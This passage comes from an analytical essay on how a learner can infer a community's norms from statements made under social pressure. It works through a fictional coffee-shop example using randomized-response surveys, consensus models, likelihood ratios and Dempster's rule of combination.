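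Moral trust is suited to deciding what is right, but learning what the residents believe requires only that they be honest. The 2022 program trusted everyone equally, so using moral trust for this purpose would have caused a problem only once somebody tried to weight speakers differently.

### Checking words against conduct

An outside observer could instead check whether people live by what they say. Demarcus's outburst in the shop looks sincere if he wears shoes on his days off and complains about friends who don't, and less so if he goes barefoot whenever he can. Olson rejects this method because behaviour does not always match belief either. Demarcus might truly believe that shoes are obligatory and still never wear them. People also disapprove of many things without scolding anyone.

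People's conduct can be evidence of their beliefs, even though the two don't always match. If people who believe in a rule follow it more often than people who don't, following it is some evidence of believing in it. Braghieri relied on this when he used students' donations to judge how informative their statements were.

Conduct is better evidence of whether a statement is reliable when it wasn't under the same pressure as the statement. Demarcus may wear shoes at work because his boss insists, so wearing them adds little to what he says there. Going barefoot at home on a Sunday would be much stronger evidence of what he thinks.

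Olson also objects to using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. To apply it to Demarcus, a listener would need to know how likely it was, before he spoke, that he believed in the shoe rule, and how likely he would be to state the rule if he believed in it and if he didn't. Olson asks how anyone could know these probabilities without reading minds. But his own hypothesis requires hearers to estimate how often they would be honest in front of a boss. If they can do that, they can also estimate how often they would say shoes are required if they believed it and if they didn't. Researchers can do better by estimating these rates from data.

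### Asking people in private

The reliability of an opinion depends on where people give it, which Olson notes is the appeal of secret ballots. The simplest way to use this is to ask some people in private and others in public, as Braghieri did. If 40 per cent of the island's baristas say in private that customers must wear shoes, and 87 per cent say so with their bosses present, then of the 60 in every 100 who reject the rule in private, at least 47 would endorse it in public. The number could be slightly higher, because a few who support the rule in private might deny it in public.

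This calculation assumes that the private answers are honest. But a barista may suspect that the researcher will talk to the boss, or may not want to tell a stranger. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way for people to answer without revealing their position even to the interviewer. Everyone belongs to either group A or group B, and the researcher wants to know the share in A. Each person spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see, which points to A with a known probability p and otherwise to B. The person says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to their own group.

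If π is the share of people in A, and everyone answers truthfully, then the share who say "yes" is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The researcher knows p and observes λ, so can solve for π:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Let A be the baristas who think shoes are required and B those who don't, and let the spinner point to A three times in four. If 45 per cent say "yes", the estimated share of baristas in A is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 40 per cent. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" what that barista thinks, because it could come from someone in A whose spinner pointed to A or someone in B whose spinner pointed to B.

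This privacy makes each answer less informative. Warner calculates that with the spinner's p at 0.75, a survey needs about 400 people to estimate an evenly split opinion with a standard deviation of 0.05. Direct questions would need only about 100 if everyone told the truth. The answers contain no information at p = 0.5, and the spinner provides no privacy at p = 1.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much people would otherwise lie, and in which direction. In one of Warner's comparisons, 60 per cent of a population belongs to A, and a tenth of B's members claim to belong to A when asked directly. A direct survey of 1,000 people then overestimates A's share by four percentage points. With p at 0.9, the spinner reduces the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, to about a fifth of the direct survey's. With p at 0.6, it makes the error more than three times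 as large. If the groups are equal in size and lie equally often, the lies cancel out and the direct survey is always more accurate. Lies told under pressure from a boss seldom cancel out, because the pressure pushes everyone the same way.

Other devices can replace the spinner. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German bioethics centre, describes a doping survey that used the birthdays of participants' mothers. Participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer "yes" whatever they had taken. The researchers did not know the birthdays, so they could not tell why any individual had said "yes". But they knew how common such birthdays were, so they could work out the share of dopers. This method protects people who say "yes" better than it reassures them, since an anxious athlete still has a reason to lie when only a "no" looks completely innocent.

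In a list experiment, which needs no device, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give one a list of harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee in the morning". The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement, here "customers should have to wear shoes". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. However, someone who agrees with every item on the longer list still reveals their view, so researchers have to choose the harmless items carefully.

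All these techniques produce estimates for groups, so they can show that most baristas dislike the shoe rule but not whether Demarcus does. They also depend on people trusting the procedure, because a barista who thinks the spinner is a trick has no more reason to be honest than when asked directly. Warner acknowledges that whether people will trust it is an empirical question.

### Estimating competence from agreement

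A traveller who can't organise a survey may still be able to question a few people about many customs. Anthropologists often do this without knowing the right answers or which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both at once from the informants' answers.

A simple version with yes-or-no questions shows how this is possible. Suppose that each informant either knows the answer or guesses as if tossing a coin. Let D₁ and D₂ be the shares of answers that two informants know. They always agree when both know the answer, and otherwise agree half the time, so the share of questions on which they match is

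D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Suppose a librarian and a fisherman give the same answer to 86 per cent of questions, the librarian and a student to 77 per cent, and the fisherman and the student to 74 per cent. Doubling each share and subtracting one gives the product of each pair's competences, which is 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 respectively. The librarian's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, or 0.81, so the librarian knows 90 per cent of the answers. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for the fisherman and 60 per cent for the student. The traveller has ranked all three without knowing any of the answers, and can rely more on the librarian where they disagree. According to *Culture as Consensus*, the full model gives good results in familiar areas of culture with as few as four informants.

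Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a similar problem in medicine, where the people who record a patient's details make mistakes and nobody has the true record. Their method is now common for combining answers from online workers. According to Toloka's documentation for *DawidSkene*, a program for this purpose, the computer repeats two steps. It estimates the probability of each possible answer from the workers' responses and estimated error rates, then uses those probabilities in place of the unknown truth to recalculate each worker's error rates.

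The program keeps a separate set of error rates for each true answer. This is useful because a person may be more accurate when one answer is true than when another is. For example, a nurse who often misses rashes but never reports one that isn't there can be right as often as a nurse who reports many that aren't there, even though they make very different errors.

These methods infer knowledge from agreement. *Cultural consensus analysis*, a University of Manchester guide for researchers, stresses that this works only if informants answer independently of one another and the questions have a single set of correct answers. It compares inferring knowledge under these conditions to recovering a test's lost answer key from the best students' answers.

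A shared boss violates the first condition. Suppose four baristas answer twenty questions about customs in the shop while their boss listens. Three repeat his views on almost every question, and the fourth describes what the staff really think. Because the three agree with one another, the calculation rates them as highly competent and the honest barista as ignorant, and it returns the boss's opinions as the answer key.

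Questioning more employees in public would not help. If 87 per cent of baristas endorse the shoe rule in front of their bosses and 40 per cent do so in private, a larger public sample brings the estimate closer to 87 and makes the traveller more confident in the wrong figure. Informants who depend on different people, such as a retired barista, a customer and the owner of a rival shop, would be more useful. Pressure from one boss is less likely to explain agreement among them, though a taboo shared by the whole island still might.

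The boss's opinions may be the correct answers if the traveller wants to know which rules the shop enforces. But the method works poorly for private beliefs, even without pressure, because islanders who sincerely disagree have no single correct answer, and the calculation would treat the minority as mistaken. The method suits questions that an informant can get right or wrong, such as "would most people here object to bare feet?"

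### Why one number is not enough

Pressure usually favours one answer, so the same speaker in the same situation can be a poor source for one statement and an excellent source for its opposite. Suppose that, in front of the boss, 98 per cent of baristas who think shoes are required say so, and 80 per cent of those who think shoes are not required also say they are. Among 200 baristas, half with each belief, 178 would say shoes are required, but only 98 of them (55 per cent) would believe it. The other 22 would say shoes are not required, and 20 of them (91 per cent) would believe it.

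| Statement in front of the boss | 100 who think shoes are required | 100 who think shoes are not required |
|---|---|---|
| "Required" | 98 | 80 |
| "Not required" | 2 | 20 |

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a statement is from a speaker who believes it than from one who does not. For "required" it is 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the statement hardly distinguishes supporters from opponents. For "not required" it is 0.20 / 0.02, or 10. If a traveller starts with even odds, they should be 55 per cent sure that a barista who says "required" means it, because out of 100 supporters and 100 opponents, 178 would say "required" and 98 of those would mean it. For a barista who says "not required", the figure is 91 per cent, or 20 out of 22.

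Of the 200 baristas, 118 say what they think, so a single reliability figure for this situation would be 59 per cent. That is slightly too high for "required" and far too low for "not required". Olson's hypothesis has this defect because it uses how honest the hearer would be in a situation to estimate the reliability of whatever the speaker says there. Olson acknowledges that his theory assumes reliability can be reduced to real numbers, but does not discuss this difficulty.

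The difference could change whom the traveller believes. If Mary would speak her mind nine times in ten whichever view she held, the likelihood ratio for her whisper is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If Demarcus had announced in front of his boss that nobody needs shoes, the ratio would have been 10, making his remark slightly stronger evidence than hers. A rule that assigned a reliability of 0.3 to everything he said after a scolding would have heavily discounted that remark. What he actually shouted is weak evidence, about as weak as the traveller supposed.

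A hearer can repair the hypothesis by asking both how often they would call shoes required here if they believed it and how often they would if they didn't. The two answers give a likelihood ratio for each statement, and they no longer depend on whether the hearer agrees with the boss. But they are still guesses about someone else's position, so the surgeon would make a mistake here too.

Researchers can estimate the same two rates from data. Warner's comparisons include separate chances of telling the truth for members of A and B, which would be 0.98 and 0.20 in this example. Researchers would need to know what the same people say in private and in public, because different pairs of rates can produce the same overall gap between one group's private answers and another's public ones. However, people they ask twice may repeat themselves to seem consistent.

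The weak ratio is easier to estimate than the strong one. If 95 per cent of supporters endorsed the rule in front of the boss instead of 98, the ratio for "required" would stay at about 1.2, but the ratio for "not required" would fall from 10 to 4. If 99 per cent endorsed it, the second ratio would rise to 20. The strength of defiance as evidence therefore depends on how often supporters of a rule deny it in front of someone who enforces it. Such denials are rare, and a survey of 100 supporters might find two or none. Some would be slips of the tongue or jokes, so a traveller who hears Demarcus defy his boss should first make sure that he is serious.

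## When authority justifies more weight

Nobody supervises the boss in his own coffee shop, so the traveller has less reason to doubt his sincerity than Demarcus's. A retired islander on a bench can talk just as freely, but the boss also has authority, a recognised position from which a person may set, apply or enforce rules for others. Suppose the scolding really was about shoes, and the boss said, "Customers must wear shoes in here." Whether his position gives those words extra weight depends on what the traveller wants to learn from them.

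A boss's words may reveal what he believes or pass on what he knows about other people's views. They may also create a rule, warn of a punishment, or change what listeners will accept in future. One reprimand can do all of these, but his rank matters a great deal for some of them and not at all for others. A learner therefore shouldn't give his words more weight for every purpose.

### One opinion among many

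If the question is what share of Flarps privately think shoes are required, the boss counts once. Suppose 20 islanders answer candidly and 8 of them (40 per cent) think so. Adding the boss, who agrees with them, makes it 9 out of 21, or 43 per cent. Counting him as ten people because of his position would make it 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, which would wrongly suggest that most Flarps hold this view.

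A manager's position can even make his statements poor evidence of what he believes. Managers announce many rules because an owner or insurer wants them, much as Graham's creationist schoolteacher taught evolution because her job required it. If a manager would tell customers to wear shoes whatever he thought about it, the likelihood ratio of his statement is 1, and the traveller learns nothing about his views. An owner who answers to nobody is more likely to have chosen the rule himself, but he may have chosen it because he worries about broken glass, and may go barefoot everywhere else.

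### What a boss knows about other people

The boss may want to report more than his own opinion. If he says "people here expect shoes", he is making a claim about what other Flarps expect of one another. He may well deserve extra weight on this because he sees hundreds of customers a week and hears complaints that a traveller never would. This weight comes from his knowledge, so a barista who has spent as many hours at the counter may know just as much and deserve as much weight, if he can speak freely.

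Power can also keep people from learning the facts. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the island's baristas supported the shoe rule in private, but 87 per cent did so in front of their bosses. Bosses who asked their staff could then sincerely report 87 per cent support, under no pressure themselves, even though this is more than double the true share. A colleague whom the staff trust would be a better source on what they believe. Bosses are better placed to learn what customers think, because customers can buy their coffee elsewhere and have little to lose by contradicting them.

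He may also misreport what he knows. Someone who wants obedience has a reason to present his own preference as what everybody wants. But the traveller should take him seriously if he admits that his staff find the rule silly, because that admission doesn't strengthen his authority.

Online moderators have authority over a norm, whether or not they know it well. Gürkan and Suchow (2022), in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, studied two Reddit forums, r/truerateme and r/rateme, where people post photographs of their faces and others rate their attractiveness from 0 to 10. The first forum has a defined rating scale, and its moderators warn users who rate too high or too low. The second is looser and leaves more room for personal impressions. They collected 173,331 ratings from the first forum and 119,105 from the second, from October 2017 to June 2021, and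 fitted a mathematical model to the first.

The model extends the method of Romney and colleagues, which infers the right answers and the informants' competence together. Each photograph has a consensus rating, and a user's own ratings scatter around it, less widely if the user is more competent. Gürkan and Suchow assume that competence grows with t, the number of ratings a user has already given:

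E(t) = E(0) + (E∞ − E(0))(1 − e^(−Lt))

E(0) is the user's competence on arrival, E∞ is a ceiling that all users share, and L is how fast each user learns. The model also includes reactions to ratings from ordinary members and moderators. Members vote ratings up or down, and the share of upvotes falls as a rating gets further from the consensus. Moderators post warnings, and the chance of a warning rises with the size of the error, up to a maximum chance.

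The model estimates each ordinary user's competence from the data but treats every moderator as knowing the consensus with high precision. Because it gives moderators extra weight from the start, its results cannot show that they deserve it. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that moderators can be biased or have low competence, and suggest that later work could estimate each moderator's competence too.

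Ordinary members seem to have been quite capable of spotting errors. Gürkan and Suchow's estimates imply that about half of voters upvote a rating that is a tenth of a point away from the consensus, and about 4 per cent upvote one that is half a point away. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Reddit doesn't publish how many people voted, so the model had to infer that as well. But they suggest that a newcomer could learn much of the forum's standard from the votes of people with no official position.

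### Words that make a rule

When a boss states a rule of the shop, he may be setting the rule as well as reporting it. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some utterances to do things rather than to describe them. He called those that exercise a power, such as appointing someone or forbidding something, *exercitives*. If the owner of a coffee shop announces that customers must wear shoes, his announcement makes that the rule, so he cannot be mistaken about it in the way that a customer can.

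How reliably the owner's statements reflect his beliefs then stops mattering, because he can require shoes even if he finds them ridiculous. If he announces the rule in front of a wealthy investor who cares about hygiene, a learner who gives his statement a reliability of 0.3 would be sensibly cautious about his beliefs, but wrong to doubt the rule as much. Olson's record of testimony includes the speaker but not the speaker's powers, so the owner's announcement and a customer's opinion are recorded the same way. That suits Olson's purpose of learning beliefs, but a learner who wanted to know the rules would also need to record who can make them.

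One person's word settles the matter only if he holds the relevant position, the matter falls within it, and he is making a rule. "Get your shoes on!" may be an order for that afternoon only, because somebody has dropped a glass. A shop manager who works for the owner may be applying the owner's rule rather than making one. He is then a well-informed witness to the rule, and the owner could correct him.

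This partly answers the complaint that people in authority are out of touch. A boss may not know what his baristas think of the shoe rule, because they are afraid to tell him, but he usually knows what the rule is, because he wrote it or has to apply it every day. Officials sometimes forget exceptions, and some bluff about rules that don't exist, so a traveller with a lot at stake should still ask to see the rule in writing.

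Whether a rule of this kind is a norm of the community is harder to settle. *Emergence In the Loop* (Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini, 2007) describes two traditions that nobody has satisfactorily combined. Philosophers of law think of norms as issued by central authorities. Game theorists think of social norms as conventions that emerge from many people's dealings without explicit agreement. On the legal view, one sentence from someone with authority can establish a norm, whereas on the game-theoretic view there is no norm until people start to behave accordingly.

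*A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) proposes a test for whether a norm has emerged in a multi-agent system, which is a group of computer programs that interact and make their own decisions. An authority may inform the programs of a norm, but each program decides whether to adopt it, and the norm has emerged only when a certain percentage have adopted it. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and all ten baristas in a shop enforce the shoe rule but only four accept it. If adopting a norm requires more than obeying it, the rule is in force but has not become a norm among the baristas.

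The same framework lets ordinary members ask for changes, which specialised programs then turn into new or revised norms. In a workplace run like that, the staff's requests would have helped to shape an announced rule, so the traveller could give the boss's announcement some extra weight even as evidence of the staff's opinions. It would not deserve that extra weight if he had made up the rule alone.

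The kind of rule matters too, since work by Turiel and others suggests that people give authority less say over moral questions than over conventions. If the boss told his staff to overcharge tourists, the traveller would learn something about the shop's practices but very little about what Flarps find acceptable.

### Warnings and threats

A traveller who only wants to avoid a scene needs to know what the boss will do. The boss's word deserves more weight than other speakers' here, because he is talking about his own future conduct and has the power to carry it out. When he says "you'll get thrown out for that", he is announcing a plan, while a customer who says the same thing is guessing what the boss will do.

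How much extra weight an authority's warning deserves depends on how often the authority follows through. The moderators of r/truerateme had a reputation for strictness to maintain, but Gürkan and Suchow estimated their vigilance at only 0.17, so even a wildly mistaken rating drew a warning only about one time in six.

But a small risk adds up over repeated visits. If a coffee shop enforced its shoe rule that rarely, someone who came in barefoot once would probably hear nothing about it. Someone who did it ten times would have about an 84 per cent chance of at least one scolding, assuming each visit carried the same independent risk. A passing traveller could therefore reasonably take the boss's warning less seriously than a regular customer should.

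Even a warning that always comes true may not reflect a norm. Suppose a thug demands money from everyone who crosses a bridge. His threats are strong evidence of what will happen to people who refuse, but they aren't evidence that anyone thinks people ought to pay. Andrighetto and colleagues ask how to distinguish sanctions based on a norm from mere coercion, and how to build agents that can do so. They pose this as a problem for their research project and do not offer a test.

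The traveller in the coffee shop could start by watching the other customers. If they nod when the boss tells someone to put on shoes, he probably has some support, but if they look embarrassed, he may have none. The traveller could also see whether the boss lets his friends go barefoot, which would suggest that he cares more about showing who is in charge than about shoes. Neither sign is conclusive, because the customers may be wary of the boss too. An absence of sanctions also doesn't show that there is no norm, since people may follow one so regularly that nobody needs to be punished.

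### When a statement changes the norm

A prominent speaker can change what the traveller is trying to find out. On the hypothetical island of 100 adults, 70 believed that the others thought everyone should wear shoes. Suppose the mayor says on the radio that decent people wear them, and the number who believe this rises to 85. The mayor's statement then helps predict what Flarps will expect of one another next month, even if 80 of the 100 still privately consider shoes optional. The same statement from an unknown islander would have changed nothing, so the mayor's prominence justifies giving the statement extra weight in this case.

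The mayor's authority justifies extra weight only for a forecast. If the traveller wants to know what people expected on the day before the broadcast, the mayor's ability to persuade them afterwards is irrelevant. His statement also makes older evidence less useful, because anyone who told the traveller last week what islanders expect was describing a situation that has changed. Fiorin's experiment on donations suggests that such changes can be quick.

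The two Reddit forums offer some evidence about the influence of people who enforce rules. In r/truerateme, users' ratings moved closer to the consensus as they gained experience. Ratings did not converge with experience in r/rateme, where moderation was looser. The comparison cannot show that moderation caused the agreement, because users chose which forum to join and the forums also differed in other ways.

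Gürkan and Suchow also could not tell whether individual users had learned the standard or whether those who rated badly had been sanctioned and left. Newcomers whose ratings already matched the standard tended to be more involved in the forum later (a correlation of 0.38), so departures may explain part of the result. Similarly, a boss could end up with a staff who sincerely agree with him by dismissing every barista who objects to shoes, without changing anyone's mind.

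Some designers of artificial agents have been wary of letting one speaker's order establish a norm. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes EMIL-A, a design in which an agent records the source, action, type of input and observer for whatever it sees or hears. The type can be behaviour or one of several kinds of message. Telling an agent "you must answer when asked" or "it is impolite not to answer" creates a candidate norm, which the agent stores temporarily. The agent then pays more attention to anything that fits the candidate norm, such as other agents answering or asking for answers.

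The agent comes to believe that a candidate norm is in force when the share of others it has seen complying passes a threshold. If no further sign of the norm appears within a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate. A message can draw the agent's attention to a possible norm but is never enough to establish it. The agent records the source of each message, but nothing in these steps gives a boss's "must" more weight than a customer's.

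This protects the agent from a pompous customer and from a boss whom everyone ignores, but not from a boss whom everyone fears, because a barista who wears shoes only to keep his job counts towards the threshold as much as one who approves of the rule. The design is also slow when authority does settle the matter. A new employee who waited to see how many colleagues wore shoes before accepting that the owner required them might be fired within the week.

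### Whom a rule covers

Even someone with the power to make a rule can make it only for certain people and places. The boss's reprimand was clearer than most because he said "in here". If he had only snapped "shoes!" at Demarcus, the traveller would have had to work out whether the rule applied to one barista, all the staff or everyone in the shop.

In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) tested how people make this kind of inference. They showed 480 adults an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants, usually from two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking it too, including a purple, spiky visitor from neither group. They then repeated the task for a second item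 of clothing.

The researchers varied how much of the island belonged to the group that the four offenders came from. This matters because four offenders from a small minority would be a strange coincidence if the rule covered everybody. In the researchers' model, the probability of seeing n particular offenders under a given rule is

(1 / size)ⁿ

where size is the share of ribbon-wearers whom the rule covers. A rule for everyone has a size of 1. A rule that covers only a group making up a fifth of the island has a size of 0.2, so four offenders from that group are 5⁴, or 625, times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. For a group that makes up half the island, the likelihood ratio is only 16.

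| Offenders' group, as a share of the island | Likelihood ratio for the narrow rule | Judgements that a ribbon-wearer from outside the group broke the rule | Judgements that the visitor broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 16 | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 71% | 72% |

Participants nearly always applied the rule to other ribbon-wearers from the offenders' own group, and they were more willing to extend it to outsiders when that group was larger. The researchers also asked them to write the rule down. Broad rules, such as "no hats allowed", made up 30 per cent of the answers in the 20 per cent condition and 78 per cent in the single-group condition.

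The participants also read the rules more broadly than the likelihood ratios alone would justify. Someone who started with even odds should have given the broad rule a chance of about 0.2 per cent in the first condition and 6 per cent in the second. Partington and colleagues attribute the difference to people expecting rules to be broad before they see any evidence. But this expectation would have to vary greatly in strength. To arrive at 28 per cent in the first condition, a person would have to start out thinking a broad rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one. To arrive at 48 per cent in the third, they would have to start out thinking it only about twice as likely. Perhaps people differ widely in what they expect, or perhaps they respond to group sizes less sharply than the formula predicts.

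The experiment also left out the difficulties the traveller has with a boss. Participants knew the island had a rule and had no reason to doubt the voice that identified the offenders. The model assumes that the offenders are a random sample of the people the rule applies to, but bosses do not scold people at random.

Suppose that a fifth of the barefoot people in the coffee shop are staff, and the boss scolds four people, all of them staff. The formula again gives a likelihood ratio of 625 to 1 in favour of a staff-only rule. But he may want customers to wear shoes just as much, and say nothing because he would lose their business. If he would never scold a customer under either rule, four scolded staff members are equally probable under both, and the likelihood ratio is 1. He also can't discipline strangers in the street, so his scolding people only in his shop doesn't show that the rule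 applies only there.

If Demarcus was applying his boss's rule when he shouted at a customer, and had not misunderstood it, the rule covers more than the staff. But his shout doesn't show that the rule applies to the rest of the island. Ten colleagues shouting the same thing wouldn't show that either, because they may all be passing on a single instruction.

A rule for staff is particularly weak evidence about the island, because employers often ask for clothes that nobody wears elsewhere. Cooks, for example, wear hats in towns where hardly anyone else does. A rule for customers is slightly better evidence, since a shop that demanded something Flarps found outrageous would lose business. But a sign requiring shoes could also suggest that some customers would come in without them, since the owner would otherwise have little reason to put it up.

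If the island's council has power over public places, an announcement from it could settle which rule is in force in the street, though it would still be weak evidence of how many Flarps privately agree. The coffee-shop boss has no such power, so the traveller can accept his word about the shop and Mary's about public places in general, and put shoes on at the door.

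## Combining weighted statements into one inferred norm

By evening the traveller has heard several remarks about shoes and has some idea of how far to trust each one. But the same remarks and weights can support different conclusions about what the Flarps believe, depending on how the traveller combines them. Olson looks for a function that merges two pieces of testimony at a time until one belief for the whole group remains. He first lists the properties this function should have, which he calls axioms, and then builds a formula to fit them.

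### What the formula has to satisfy

Two of the axioms require that the traveller reach the same view whether they meet Mary or Demarcus first (commutativity), and whether they update after every remark or merge the remarks in batches (associativity). Another axiom, idempotence, requires that counting the same remark twice has no effect, so going over Mary's whisper again shouldn't make the traveller any surer that she was right.

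Under *conjunctive pooling*, the function assigns the statements' joint support to what they have in common. If Mary says that shoes are omissible and a fisherman says that they are optional, both can be right only if shoes are optional, so their joint support goes to "optional." Statements strengthen each other when they agree and weaken each other when they conflict. The function must also be *non-dictatorial*, meaning that no speaker's statement may completely override another's. Olson also requires deontic consistency, which means that the learner must not conclude both that the Flarps consider shoes obligatory and that they consider them omissible.

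Olson applies the axioms about order only after the learner has interpreted each remark and judged its reliability, but order can affect that judgement. A traveller who heard five people demand shoes before meeting Mary might have thought her badly informed. Order also matters if the norm changes, since remarks made before the mayor's broadcast describe different expectations from those made after it.

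Conjunctive pooling makes the stronger assumption that the statements reflect a single belief held by the group. If half the Flarps sincerely want shoes and half don't, there is no shared belief to infer from their statements.

### Dempster's rule

Olson represents uncertain statements with a *belief function*, a measure of evidence that can support a set of answers without dividing the support among them. The learner distributes one unit of support, called *mass*, over sets of answers. For Mary's whisper, 0.9 goes to the set {optional, impermissible} and the remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all three statuses, which provides no information. For Demarcus's shout, 0.3 goes to {obligatory} and the remaining 0.7 goes to the set of all three, so it does not count against obligatory.

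Two numbers then describe the support for any answer A. *Belief* adds up the mass on sets that lie wholly inside A, and *plausibility* adds up the mass on every set that overlaps with A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), for all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), for all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

Belief is the support A definitely has, and plausibility is the support it would have if all the undecided mass favoured it. After Mary's remark alone, omissible has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1.

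To merge two bodies of evidence, Olson starts from a formula that the statistician Arthur Dempster published in 1967. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the answers that the two sets share:

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K), for all A and B with A ∩ B = C

K, which measures conflict, is the sum of the products for which A and B share nothing. The products for Mary and Demarcus are as follows.

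| | Mary: omissible (0.9) | Mary: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Conflict: 0.27 | Obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus: no information (0.7) | Omissible: 0.63 | Undecided: 0.07 |

The 0.27 represents the possibility that both statements are reliable. They can't both be reliable if the group has only one belief, so the rule discards the 0.27 and divides the remaining values by 0.73. Omissible ends up with 0.863, obligatory with 0.041, and 0.096 remains undecided.

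Not everyone accepts that Dempster's rule is the right way to merge evidence. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, discusses problems with earlier justifications and offers a set of assumptions that only this rule satisfies. The case for the rule then depends on those assumptions, and the traveller has good reason to question the assumption that the sources are independent.

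To get a verdict from these numbers, Olson counts a norm as believed when the mean of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Omissible has a belief of 0.863 and a plausibility of 0.959, so its mean is 0.911 and it passes. Optional and impermissible on their own each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.959, for a mean of 0.479, so neither passes. The traveller therefore concludes, as in the story, that the Flarps don't require shoes, but can't tell whether they forbid them.

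The verdicts can't contradict each other under this test. The plausibility of an answer is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so the means for the two always add up to 1, and they can't both reach 0.9. Any threshold above 0.5 would also prevent contradictions. Olson says he chose 0.9 arbitrarily, and suggests that a lower threshold would describe a gullible learner and a higher one a sceptic.

### A narrow verdict

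A mean of 0.911 is not far above 0.9, so it is worth checking how much the verdict depends on Demarcus's reliability, which the traveller could only guess. If his reliability is r and Mary's stays at 0.9, the mean for omissible is

0.95(1 − r) / (1 − 0.9r)

This falls below 0.9 once r exceeds about 0.36. A traveller who expected to be honest four times in ten after a scolding, instead of three, would get 0.89, too low for a verdict. At r = 0.9, omissible and obligatory tie. Nobody can estimate their own honesty when a boss is watching to within six percentage points, so the example is less conclusive than Olson's "quite certain" suggests.

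The threshold matters as much as the reliability. With a threshold of 0.85, the verdict would stay the same for any r up to about 0.54. With a threshold of 0.96, the traveller would not believe Mary even if nobody had contradicted her, because her remark alone gives a mean of 0.95.

### When one speaker repeats himself

Demarcus may shout at every barefoot customer who comes in. If the traveller counts each shout as new evidence with a reliability of 0.3, n shouts have a combined reliability of 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which gives the following results.

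| Shouts | Mean for omissible | Mean for obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

After the second shout, the verdict is no longer that people may go without shoes, and after the thirteenth, it is that they must wear them. But if one scolding explains all thirteen shouts, the traveller learned nothing more about Demarcus's beliefs from the last twelve.

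Dempster's rule isn't idempotent, and Olson modifies it to deal with repetition. His version tracks which statements each result is based on. If one result includes all the statements behind the other, the modified rule returns the more inclusive result unchanged, and if the two share no statements, it applies Dempster's rule. This stops the traveller from counting a single shout twice, but a second shout is a new statement, so the traveller still counts it in full.

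Using only each speaker's most recent statement, as Olson suggests, would prevent this. However, the latest statement isn't always the most informative. If Demarcus privately tells the traveller on Monday evening that the rule is silly, then shouts at a customer on Tuesday morning, this method would discard his candid remark and keep the one he made under pressure. Keeping each speaker's most reliable statement would avoid that, but it would miss changes of mind.

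The modified rule also leaves some combinations undefined. Suppose the traveller has combined Mary's and Demarcus's remarks, and a companion has combined Demarcus's with a fisherman's. Both results include Demarcus's remark, but neither includes everything in the other, so the rule doesn't define their combination. If the traveller first adds the fisherman's remark to their own result, the rule applies, because that result now includes everything the companion heard. So grouping matters in such cases, despite the axiom, although a learner who adds statements one at a time will never encounter the problem. Olson thinks some function could probably separate the overlapping evidence, and leaves it for future work.

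### Leaving room for doubt

Dempster's rule can also eliminate the effect of a speaker's statement entirely. If the traveller gave Mary's remark a reliability of 1, all of Demarcus's 0.3 would conflict with it, rescaling would remove that 0.3, and omissible would get a mass of 1. Olson prevents this by requiring some doubt about every statement. When a body of evidence leaves no mass on the set of all three statuses, he takes a small amount ε from the other masses and assigns it to that set. With ε at 0.1, the reliability of Mary's remark falls from 1 to 0.9, and Demarcus's statement affects the result again.

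This also answers a well-known objection by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose two anthropologists have studied the Flarps. One gives 0.99 to shoes being obligatory and 0.01 to optional, and the other gives 0.99 to impermissible and 0.01 to optional. They agree only on the answer both consider very unlikely, so Dempster's rule makes it certain that shoes are optional. Setting ε to 0.1 gives a much more sensible result, with about 0.47 each for obligatory and impermissible and only 0.01 for optional.

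Because the adjustment applies only to evidence that leaves no doubt, it can give a perfectly reliable speaker less influence than a slightly unreliable one. With the same ε, a speaker whose reliability is 1 drops to 0.9, while one whose reliability is 0.95 stays at 0.95. Capping every speaker's reliability at 1 − ε would fix this.

The non-dictatorial axiom stops a confident speaker from cancelling a doubtful one, but it still lets a learner ignore a speaker altogether. Formally, it requires that any set of answers with some mass before merging still has some mass afterwards. If the traveller gives Demarcus a reliability of 0, all the mass from his statement is on the set of three statuses. That set keeps some mass after merging, so the axiom is satisfied even though his statement has no effect.

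### Echoes

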